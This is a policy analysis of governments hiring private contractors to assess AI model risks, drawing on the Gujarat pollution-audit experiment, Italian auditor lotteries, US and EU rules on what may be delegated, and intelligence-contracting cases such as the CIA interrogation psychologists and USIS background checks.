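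A contractor can also capture the government if the government comes to depend on it. Hart and colleagues imagine a private firm running American foreign policy under a contract that sets out a policy for each country. When Russia renounces communism, the government wants a different policy and has to pay whatever the firm asks to change it. AI changes at least as unpredictably as foreign affairs. If a new model has an ability the contract doesn't cover, and only the contractor knows how to test for it, the contractor can charge what it likes. It can also steer the agency towards the risks it is good at measuring, perhaps without meaning to. The European Commission will hold the tests its contractors build, which helps, but the contractors' know-how will leave with their staff.

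Government employees can abuse their position too, but according to Hart and colleagues, a government can dismiss an official on suspicion, while it usually has to wait for a clear breach before it can act against a contractor. Evidence of a breach can be hard to get. They describe how ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, told its guards not to share information with the government officials who worked on the premises, and encouraged the immigration service to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre.

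### Reputation, competition and professional norms

Defenders of private assessment can fairly reply that an assessor has a reputation to protect. Brundage and colleagues argue that an independent auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work. In the renewal example, a firm caught slanting its report might lose all its clients rather than one, and those clients could easily be worth more than £6 million. But this deterrent works only if someone catches the firm and if clients want accuracy, since an evaluator can also build a reputation for leniency.

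Competition might help, because a government with several suppliers can drop a bad one. It works best when buyers can judge what they are getting. Hart and colleagues expect it to do more for schools than for hospitals, since parents can compare schools but patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. An agency that buys an AI assessment because it lacks the expertise to do one is more like the patient, since it may not be able to tell whether the assessor did the work well.

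Professional norms can also help keep assessors honest. Many scientists would be ashamed to publish a result they did not believe, and established professions can expel people who do. But AI evaluation is only beginning to acquire formal rules. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation and say it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure warns readers about a conflict, but the evaluator still has a stake in the result.

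### The Gujarat experiment

The market for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had some form of each of these protections, but the plants chose and paid their own auditors. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. They needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for inaccurate reports.

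In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

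Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever the audit found. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not where. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

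Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors of those plants. The auditors had reported that 7% of the readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, were over the legal limit. In the back-checks, 59% were over. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

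The new rules reduced these false passes by about 80%, but suspiciously many readings still fell just inside the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

The plants also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. The size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules influence it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard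 deviations. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts needed one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and plants would still look for lenient auditors unless auditors were randomly assigned. Some separate evidence suggests the bonus helped, because reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when it began. That comparison was not part of the randomisation, so something else that changed at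 the same time may have caused the rise.

The audits in Gujarat give little reason to expect competition or professional norms to keep assessors honest. Competition had driven the average price of an audit down to about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The easiest way for auditors to work at that price was to skip some of the measurements. The formal safeguards did not prevent this, partly because the regulator distrusted the reports and gave most of them only a cursory review.

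Reputation worked a little better. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated the accuracy of 17 auditors whom plants had hired under the old rules. Fifteen appeared to under-report pollution, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, but the best were roughly accurate. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few auditors this could be chance. Plants with more accurate auditors also faced fewer costly penalties. The paper's best explanation is that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator they had little to hide. A reputation for honesty was therefore valuable mainly to the plants that least needed watching. Likewise, AI developers may seek out a strict evaluator when they are confident in their model and avoid one when the model is worrying.

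Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives the regulator no say in who audits whom, and plants now pay a fixed amount. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they do not mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. Private auditors were needed because nearly half of the technical and other approved posts at the state pollution boards were empty, a problem that will be familiar to an AI agency.

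### When the client is a public body

The Gujarat plants were private companies with reasons to hide information from the state. There is also evidence from Italy on public bodies that choose their own auditors. Mayors chose their towns' auditors until a 2011 reform introduced selection by lottery, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended. Because these terms ended at different times, Vannutelli could compare towns that already had a randomly chosen auditor with towns still waiting for one.

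The share of auditors who got a second term in the same town fell from 57% under the old system to 1% under the lottery. Towns with the new auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly by collecting more property tax. The effects were larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment. Vannutelli calls this evidence only suggestive, but it is what one would expect from the renewal example. Better budgets are a less direct sign of honest auditing than Gujarat's back-checks, since the auditors also advised the towns and the lottery brought in many new people.

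### How much of this applies to AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors, but there is evidence of similar patterns elsewhere. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies the Gujarat result to AI audits, cites research on credit ratings, supply chains and accounting. In one of those studies, credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with the clients they rated. Since the problem affects so many other assessors, it probably affects AI evaluators too.

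The advice that follows depends on who has a stake in the result. In Gujarat, the money came from a research fund with no stake in whether a factory passed, but a government paying for an AI assessment may have a large one. Having the state pay instead of the developer removes one source of bias, but the Italian results suggest it could introduce another if the agency also chooses the assessor and decides whether to renew the contract.

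Gujarat's fixed fee would be fairly easy to copy. An agency can estimate what a thorough test costs, pay that amount whatever the result, and treat a very low bid as a warning. Random assignment needs a larger pool of suppliers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more wanted to take part than it could use. The British contract for cyber and autonomy testing attracted 18 bidders, so a lottery might work there, but very few organisations can assess whether a model helps someone grow a virus. Picking among them at random could also give the job to the wrong specialist. Italy's lottery brought greater benefits when the auditors had more expertise, according to a later abstract of Vannutelli's paper, so independence is probably not a good substitute for skill.

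Back-checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and get a reading close to the truth. Back-checks of AI work well enough when the task has a definite answer. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 12 of 50 hacking exercises, another team can run the same version under the same settings and check whether the score is about the same.

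Findings about whether a model would help a novice make a chemical weapon are harder to check, because repeating a human trial takes months and nobody can try the real task. If a second team gets the model to do something the first team said it could not do, the first report understated the danger. That doesn't prove bad faith, because the second team may simply have been better at prompting. If both teams find nothing, they may have missed the same thing. A Gujarat-style bonus for matching the back-check could even do harm, by rewarding evaluators for guessing what their colleagues will conclude.

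One way around this is to test the evaluator on a case where the client already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which the client secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI agency could do the same by giving a contractor a model with a hidden ability that the agency already knows about. This would measure the contractor's effort and skill fairly well but its candour less well, since a contractor might report a planted ability in an obscure model and still play down an unwelcome finding about a famous one.

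More honest assessments would not necessarily make developers behave better. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to worry about what an auditor might report. The EU's AI Office has legal powers that could give developers similar cause for worry, but the American centre depends on developers' cooperation.

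## Which parts of the work may a government hand over?

American and European law both let a government hire outsiders to study an AI model, but only public officials may decide what to do about it. A firm may write a set of chemistry questions, for example, but may not fine a developer. Some tasks are harder to classify, such as proposing the score at which a model counts as dangerous. The firm is formally only giving advice, but its proposal can leave an official with very little to decide.

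### Advice and decisions in American law

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Policy Letter 11-01, from the White House budget office's Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), gives a more detailed definition. Work is inherently governmental if it requires discretion in applying the government's authority, or value judgements in making the government's decisions. Examples include committing the United States to a course of action and significantly affecting a private person's life, liberty or property. Gathering information and offering advice or recommendations normally fall outside the definition. In 2012 the procurement office clarified that the letter covers military as well as civilian agencies, so it applies to the National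 Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War.

The letter kept the FAIR Act's definition and added two tests for doubtful cases, as the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014) explains. Under the first, some work is reserved for the government because of its nature, such as arresting someone, however little discretion the officer has. The second test limits the discretion a contractor may exercise. A contractor may not commit the government to one course of action when others were available, unless existing policy already sets a range of acceptable choices and officials oversee the result.

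Contractors can still make many choices. The letter's examples of proper discretion include which techniques to use, whom to consult, how often to test and which conclusions to emphasise. A firm that tests a model for CAISSI could therefore decide how hard to push the model and which results to put first. The law leaves these choices to the firm, although they are the ones that a wish to please the client is most likely to distort.

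Even an advisory role is improper if it is so extensive, or the contractor's product so close to the agency's final one, that it effectively pre-empts the officials' decision. If a firm drafts CAISSI's conclusion that a model is safe and an official signs it unchanged, the firm's work counts as advice only if the official understood the evidence well enough to have refused.

### The purchasing rules as rewritten

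Agencies apply all this through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rules. The council in charge of the FAR released a new version of the relevant part in September 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Parts 7, 24, and 44*, 2025). Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison, shows that the new version keeps the ban on contracting out inherently governmental work. It also keeps two lists of examples, one of work that only officials may do and one of work that contractors may usually do.

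Inspections appear on both lists. A contractor may provide inspection services, but only an official may approve a federal inspection. AI testing divides in much the same way. A contractor measures what a model can do, and an official accepts or rejects the result on the government's behalf.

Before an agency seeks bids, the official who wants the work must state in writing that none of it is inherently governmental. The statement should emphasise how far the arrangement restricts officials' discretion, their responsibility for decisions and their accountability. This is a sensible test for hiring an AI evaluator, although the official applying it works for the agency that wants the contract. White House budget officials may review the statement and change it.

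The rewrite removed rules on competitions between government staff and contractors for the same work. A further proposal, listed in the Federal Register (2026) as FAR Case 2026-002, would delete a related contract clause on the right of first refusal of employment. It would also move the rules on inherently governmental functions to the part of the FAR on service contracts, which the law firm Wiley describes as a change of location in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Wiley also notes that nearly all agencies had already adopted the 2025 texts. So the line between advice and decision is roughly where it was in 2011.

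The rules apply only to contracts for services, and the policy letter likewise concerns firms that sell to the government. CAISSI's joint research agreement with OpenMined and its testing agreements with developers are not purchases. An outside body could apparently do the same sensitive work under a partnership without any official having to certify that the work was suitable for outsiders.

### Work close to the line, and the skill to supervise it

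The policy letter has a middle category for work that is "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must first give special consideration to using its own employees. It includes analysing policy options, helping to draft regulations, evaluating another contractor, and any job that might give the contractor access to confidential business information. Much AI risk assessment probably belongs in this category, because a contractor who tests an unreleased model sees commercial secrets, and one who explains the results to officials helps them make policy.

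An agency that contracts out work closely associated with inherently governmental functions has extra duties. It must specify in the contract which decisions the contractor may make, have officials review them, deal with conflicts of interest, and assign enough qualified employees to oversee the work. It must also label the contractor's work if Congress or the public might mistake it for the government's own, so a reader of an official report on a frontier model would know which findings came from a firm. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) may do closely associated work too, but even they may not perform inherently governmental functions.

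A separate duty covers "critical" functions, which an agency needs to carry out its mission and stay in control of it. Contractors may help with these if the agency keeps enough skilled employees to understand what it needs, consider alternatives and manage the product. The agency must also be able to continue the work if the contractor fails, either with its own staff or by hiring another firm.

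Testing models for chemical and biological dangers is surely critical to CAISSI, and the centre does fairly well by this standard. It has its own team for the subject and agreements with both SecureBio and Signature Science, so if one dropped out it could use the other. Its weakness is its small size. The policy letter calls for a plan to hire or train staff when an agency relies too heavily on contractors, but CAISSI was not hiring in late September 2026.

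The current FAR text states the duty more briefly, requiring agencies to manage their contracts well enough to keep "effective official control" over the work. It omits most of the letter's detail about staff skills and numbers, so an agency could satisfy it on paper with diligent contract managers who know nothing about virology.

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy received more than 30,000 comments on its draft policy, nearly all of them copies of one form letter, whose senders asked the office to treat closely associated and critical work as inherently governmental and to reserve all intelligence activities for federal employees. About 240 people used a different form letter to warn that the policy would discourage agencies from taking full advantage of contractors. The final policy did not expand the definition as the larger group had asked, and it reserves only the direction and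 control of intelligence operations. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who believed that a contractor had in effect decided its case could complain to the agency but could not sue under the policy.

### The constitutional limit

The US Constitution also restricts what the government can hand over. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. The Court objected that the law gave private companies power over their competitors.

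The Supreme Court returned to private delegation in *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) et al. v. Consumers’ Research et al* (2025). American telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that supports access to phone and internet services. The FCC runs the fund with help from a private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, which does the calculations behind each payment. The challengers argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had then handed its power to the private company.

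A federal appeals court agreed with the challengers, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the majority held that the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice. The law firm Venable (2025) points out that the FCC can review and revise the company's calculations before they take effect.

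An ordinary AI testing contract would easily meet that standard. CAISSI can ignore anything SecureBio tells it, and because developers take part voluntarily, a bad result does not by itself cost them money or restrict what they do. The ruling would matter more if Congress created a licensing system and required the government to accept a private evaluator's verdict.

An agency would probably also satisfy the Constitution if it had the power to overrule a contractor but lacked the knowledge to tell when it should, because the ruling concerns who holds the authority to decide. The policy letter goes further and calls for government action to result from "informed, independent judgments made by government officials", and an official who cannot follow the evidence cannot make such a judgment.

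### Independent experts in the European Union

European law is more open about using outsiders. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office may do so to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the information already gathered is not enough, or to investigate risks on a European scale. Article 92(2) lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. The Commission keeps the power to demand access to the model and to fine a developer that refuses.

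These experts must meet the same Article 68(2) criteria as members of the Act's scientific panel. They need expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

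The Commission can choose experts by publishing a call for expressions of interest, keeping a standing list of those who qualify, and picking from the list without another selection. It can also directly appoint members of the scientific panel, which has 60 experts serving two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). A third option is a procedure under the EU's financial rules, apparently ordinary procurement.

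When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the developer under evaluation or any other provider. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, so someone who tested a model for a developer nine months earlier could still be appointed. The Commission must also take into account the expert's previous evaluations for the Commission, which is a small safeguard against experts who depend on repeat business from the government, although the criterion is independence from providers, not from the Commission.

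Experts must promise to keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them, because an evaluation can involve extensive access to a model. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code, and all the levels of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

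A developer can object to an expert in writing. The Commission may end an appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The regulation has no procedure for replacing an expert, so the Commission would presumably choose another from its list.

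This arrangement is better at catching harsh evaluators than lenient ones. A developer has strong reason to report that an expert works for a competitor, but little reason to report an incompetent expert who is likely to find no problems. The regulation gives nobody else a right to object. It also does not make poor work a separate ground for dismissal, though an expert's contract could.

### Do the AI Office's contractors need to meet the same criteria?

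Article 92(2) requires experts to meet independence criteria when the Commission appoints them to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. The firms that won parts of the AI Office's €9 million tender would not normally be doing that when they hold workshops, build tests or propose thresholds, so nothing in the regulation appears to require them to meet the criteria during such work. Their contracts may impose similar conditions.

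Red-teaming and uplift studies, which the firms must also carry out on request, are harder to classify. If the AI Office opened a formal evaluation of a model under Article 92 and asked FAR.AI's group to test it, the group would be doing an independent expert's job, and the Commission ought to appoint it as one and check its independence. If the Office ordered the same study of a publicly available model as part of its general monitoring, the Commission probably would not have to do either. The requirement depends on the legal purpose of the test, although a conflict of interest could bias both studies equally.

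The EU also limits delegation through the Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1958 case about private bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme for the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. The Court of Justice held that a European institution could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could supervise their use, but could not delegate wide discretion that amounted to making policy. Asking an expert to measure what a model can do fits within that limit more easily than asking one to decide how much danger Europe should accept.

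### The five stages

The two systems divide an assessment in similar ways.

| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risks and scenarios | Contractors may propose; officials set priorities | Contractors may propose; the AI Office chooses what to evaluate |
| Building tests | Contractors may do it | Contractors may do it, apparently without meeting the Article 68(2) criteria |
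| Running tests | Contractors may do it, but access to developers' secrets makes it closely associated work | Outside experts in a formal evaluation must meet the Article 68(2) criteria |
| Interpreting results | Contractors may advise; officials must reach their own conclusions | Experts may report findings; the Commission decides whether a developer has broken the Act |
| Deciding what to do | Only federal employees | Only the Commission |

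The stages are less separate than they appear in the table. A decision at one stage limits the choices at the next, so a contractor who has no part in the last stage can still strongly influence it, most clearly through thresholds.

Suppose that 10% of novices complete a dangerous task without a model and 17% complete it with one. The model passes if the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, because the rate rose by a factor of only 1.7, but it fails if the threshold is a rise of five percentage points, because the rate rose by seven. Both rules are reasonable, so whoever chooses between them before the study determines whether the model passes.

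A threshold also contains a judgement about what society should tolerate. Suppose delaying a model would cost society C and, if the model is dangerous, prevent all of the harm H that releasing it would cause. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, delay is worthwhile when p × H > C, or p > C/H. If delay costs €100 million and the possible harm is €10 billion, the government should delay the model once the probability passes 1%. If it puts the harm at €1 billion, the threshold rises to 10%.

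A virologist may know more about p than anyone in government, and can help to estimate how many people an outbreak would kill. But a virologist's expertise cannot settle how many deaths are as bad as a delayed product. That is a value judgement, and the US definition of an inherently governmental function includes making value judgements in decisions for the government. A contractor who recommends a single score has already assumed some way of weighing deaths against delay, perhaps without noticing.

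The usual legal answer is that the contractor only recommends the threshold and an official adopts it. That is a good answer if the official had a real choice, for example because the contractor offered three possible thresholds and explained which dangers each would miss and which safe models each would delay. If the contractor supplies one number and nobody at the agency knows what a different number would mean, the official's approval adds little, and the contractor has arguably pre-empted the decision under the American test.

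By the same reasoning, contractors may do more once officials have set the threshold. Existing policy then limits the contractor's discretion, as the American test requires. A firm that reports whether a model crossed the threshold is mostly measuring, although its skill at prompting the model can still affect the result.

The American rules for testing AI models' hacking ability could soon raise this problem. The June 2026 executive order requires a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models the order covers. If a firm wrote the benchmark, proposed the score at which the order would cover a model, and scored the model, the director could legally disagree with the firm but might have no independent basis for doing so.

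A short deadline would make that worse. The policy letter tells agencies to consider whether time constraints could limit their control over a contractor, and warns that using government staff may sometimes be the only way to keep control. If a contractor delivered its report on day 27 of the order's 30-day window, officials would have three days to find any mistakes.

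## What happened when the United States contracted out intelligence work?

American intelligence agencies have supervised contractors for decades, on a far larger scale than any AI testing office. Intelligence analysis resembles AI evaluation in that officials often can't check the judgments they receive, whether about what a foreign government might do or what a model might do.

The agencies lost staff after the Cold War through cuts, retirements and hiring limits, and the government encouraged them to outsource as much as possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (2015). When demand jumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001, new recruits would have taken years to train, so the agencies hired contractors, many of them former employees who already knew the work.

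Personnel rules also encouraged contracting. Congress capped the number of civilians the agencies could employ. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2008* (2007) records that the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, said these caps had increased the use of contractors. For years, retired officers who returned as employees counted towards the cap and gave up salary equal to their pensions, while those who returned as contractors did neither. So some of this contracting had little to do with whether private firms would do the work better. CAISSI, which was not hiring in September 2026, could easily end up using contractors for the same reason.

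### How many contractors, and at what cost?

The most commonly quoted figure is that 70% of the intelligence budget goes to contracts. It comes from a 2006 or 2007 slide presentation attributed to the intelligence director's senior procurement official. It covers almost everything the agencies buy, including electricity, rent and computers, so it is a poor measure of how much of the analysis contractors do.

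A better figure comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Conference Call with Dr. Ronald Sanders* (2008), in which the office's personnel chief briefed reporters on its count of contractors for fiscal year 2007. Sanders said that "core" contractors, who work as extra staff rather than building satellites or guarding doors, made up 27% of the workforce. He would not give their number but said there were around 100,000 government staff. Those staff were the other 73%, so there were about 37,000 core contractors. The count leaves out contractors paid from the separate military intelligence budget.

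The Washington Post estimated in 2010 that contractors held 265,000 of 854,000 top-secret clearances, or 31%, according to Nextgov's *Contractors in top secret programs may pose a major challenge* (2010). Both numbers were too low. The government later counted 1,419,051 such clearances, the Federation of American Scientists reported, and Priest (2011), a journalist who worked on the Post's estimate, wrote that contractors held nearly 525,000 of them. That is about 37%, although many people with clearances don't do intelligence work. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, told the Post that he couldn't find out how many contractors worked in his own office, according to the paper's *Top Secret America*.

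Contractors also cost more than civil servants. Sanders put the average annual cost at $207,000 for a contractor and $125,000 for a civil servant. Congress cited an earlier estimate of $250,000 against $126,500, according to Government Executive's *Intelligence Contractor Conversions* (2007). Sanders's figure for civil servants includes pensions and health care in retirement, but his figure for contractors excludes their firms' overheads.

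A contractor can still be cheaper for a temporary job, because the agency can stop paying when the job ends. On Sanders's figures, a contractor costs less if the job lasts under about 60% of the time the agency would have to keep an employee (125 ÷ 207). For example, a contractor would cost $414,000 for a two-year job, while an employee who stayed for four years would cost $500,000. But the agencies said they had hired only 8% of core contractors for a surge in demand or a one-off project. They had hired another 8% because funding was uncertain.

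### How contractors' work became the government's

About 19% of core contractors supported analysis and the production of reports, and 27% supported intelligence collection and other operations. Most of the rest ran computer systems or did administrative work. Nearly three-quarters of core contractors worked in government buildings, next to government staff. For several years, the official definition described them as "functionally indistinguishable" from the employees whose work they supported.

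A contracted analyst could therefore work on an assessment in a mixed team, and the agency would issue the result as its own. A minister or general who read it would have no obvious way to tell which judgements came from a contractor. This may not be a problem if an experienced official has tested the argument, but it matters more when the contractor is the only team member who knows the subject.

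Officials insisted that contractors did no inherently governmental work, but the Post's investigation found that they did it "all the time and in every intelligence and counterterrorism agency". The disagreement was partly about definitions. Sanders said the legal definition was "very narrow" and covered little beyond key decisions on resources, contracts and personnel, though he accepted that a layperson might include intelligence analysis and collection. By 2008, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, wanted to move contractors out of analysis and collection and into support jobs, or out of the agency altogether.

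### The records that auditors could not verify

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later tried to check the annual count of core contractors. Its report, *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014), covers eight civilian bodies: the CIA, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the intelligence offices of the Drug Enforcement Administration and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury. It excludes the military agencies, such as the NSA.

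The auditors compared 287 records from 2010 and 2011 with contracts, invoices and other documents. For 37% of the records, the agencies could not show how they had calculated the number of contractors. The reported cost was wrong by more than 10% in about a fifth of the records, and the paperwork on cost was incomplete for another 17%. For 40% of the records, the auditors found nothing to support the agency's stated reason for using a contractor. The sample left out some sensitive contracts, so these percentages may not hold for the eight agencies' contracts as a whole.

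The results cast doubt on the main official argument for contractors. Sanders had said that 56% of them supplied expertise that the government lacked. GAO looked at 102 records that gave this reason and found no evidence for it in 81. Some of the contracts were for running workshops or producing financial statements. The contractors may still have had rare skills, but the agencies had not documented them.

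Agencies also counted contract workers in different ways. Some used the hours that a contractor had billed, and others used the hours they had expected when they signed the contract. One contract supplied 16 full-time workers by the first method and 27 by the second. In a hypothetical unit with 24 government employees, those workers would make up 40% of the staff by the first method and 53% by the second, so the agency couldn't tell whether most of the unit were contract workers.

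Even with an accurate total, an agency cannot judge how much it depends on contractors unless it knows what each one does and whether its own staff could take over. It could replace 30 people on a computer help desk more easily than the only two who understood a foreign weapons programme. The inventory allowed only one type of work per contract, and in at least 128 of the 287 records this label left out some of the services listed.

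These faults affected what Congress knew. Officials reported that the number of core contractors had fallen by nearly a third between 2009 and 2011, but GAO attributed a significant part of the drop to new definitions and better data systems. One agency, for instance, had stopped counting its help-desk contractors. GAO could not test the figures for 2007 to 2009, partly because some agencies had lost track of what they had submitted. Sanders's 27%, the best public estimate of the contractors' share, comes from that period, so it has never had a proper audit.

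The government fixed many of the faults in the inventory. Agencies now list up to three types of work per contract and flag any that are critical or close to inherently governmental, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. But the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the departments of Energy and the Treasury never fully adopted the guidance GAO wanted on managing such work. GAO had also asked for a rule that agencies decide how many employees and how many contractors to use for each function. In 2015 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence instead removed the section on workforce planning from the relevant directive.

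### The psychologists who judged their own programme

In the CIA's interrogation programme, officials knew what two contractors were doing and still let them help judge whether it worked. This was a bigger problem than poor records.

James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen were psychologists who had worked for an Air Force school that trains American troops to resist interrogation. Neither had been an interrogator or had a background in counterterrorism or special knowledge of al-Qaeda, according to The Week's *Psychologists behind CIA interrogation techniques made $81 million*. They proposed techniques including slapping and waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a restrained prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning.

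Most of what the public knows about the contractors' role comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee. Its chair, Dianne Feinstein, presented a 500-page summary of the committee's five-and-a-half-year review in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014). The committee's staff worked from documents and did not conduct their own interviews. Several Republican members published a dissent.

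Behavioral Scientist's *Senate Report Calls CIA Tactics Inhumane and Ineffective* points out that, according to the committee, the psychologists helped persuade the CIA to use coercive methods, rather than being brought in to apply methods it had already chosen. They then interrogated some of the most important prisoners themselves. They also assessed whether prisoners, including those they had interrogated, were psychologically fit for more of the same treatment, and helped assess whether the programme was effective.

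The committee's account of the first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, shows why this was a poor arrangement. In August 2002, interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times, but he did not reveal the planned attacks on the United States that the CIA thought he knew about. The interrogation team, which included both psychologists, still considered the operation a success because its members were confident that he had nothing more to reveal. They recommended it as a template for interrogating other important prisoners.

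By that standard, the method could hardly fail, because it counted as a success if the prisoner revealed a plot, and his revealing nothing was taken to show that he had nothing to reveal. A contractor that invents a way of testing AI models could make the same mistake by concluding that a model is safe whenever its method finds no dangerous ability. An agency could expose that mistake by planting a hidden ability in a model to see whether the method finds it.

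The psychologists formed a company in 2005, and the CIA then handed it most of the programme. The contract was worth up to $180 million, and the company had received $81 million when the CIA ended the contract in 2009 (Santhanam, 2014, *Two military psychologists were paid $81 million*). The committee found that by 2008 contractors filled 85% of the positions in the CIA group that ran detention and interrogation. The CIA had also agreed to cover the company's legal costs if the work led to lawsuits or investigations, which removed much of the company's financial risk of being wrong.

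In a written response to the committee in June 2013, the CIA defended hiring the psychologists, arguing that they had the closest expertise available for unusual methods of interrogation and that it would have been negligent not to consult them. But it admitted that it should not have let them assess the effectiveness of the techniques, given their financial interest in further contracts. It also maintained that the programme had produced valuable intelligence, but said that nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it. *Pay and Suffering* (Ferran and Ross, 2014) reported that one of the psychologists rejected the committee's report outright.

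The admission matters more than the defence, because it holds even if the techniques worked and the psychologists sincerely believed in them.

### The firm that reviewed its own background checks

US Investigations Services (USIS) did background checks for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, from 1996 to 2014. Other agencies used the checks to decide whom to trust with secrets. USIS investigators interviewed people and collected records, and the firm had to review every finished report before sending the case to OPM.

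The Justice Department alleged that from March 2008 to September 2012 USIS skipped many of these reviews and told OPM that the cases were complete. People at the firm called this "dumping" or "flushing". It affected at least 665,000 investigations, about 40% of the firm's workload, according to *DOJ Sues Firm that Screened Edward Snowden and Navy Yard Shooter* (2014), an article by POGO, a group that monitors government spending.

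OPM paid USIS for each completed case, so the firm earned more in months when it sent more cases, according to the complaint quoted in JURIST's *DOJ brings fraud charges on background check firm that cleared Snowden* (2014). The Washington Times (2014) reported that OPM also gave the firm $11.7 million in performance awards between 2008 and 2010. The complaint accused senior managers of directing the practice, according to Federal News Network's *Background investigation fraud case against USIS moved to DC court*. USIS blamed a small group of individuals.

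OPM said in its defence that all 665,000 cases had gone through a later quality review, as Government Executive's *Top Contractor for Background Checks Charged With Fraud* (2014) reports. But USIS did many of those reviews itself, under a second contract for support services that included reviewing and closing cases on OPM's behalf. In 103,369 of the more demanding investigations, it had allegedly skipped the first check and then carried out the final one. This was an organisational conflict of interest, because a strict final review would have exposed the firm's own shortcuts.

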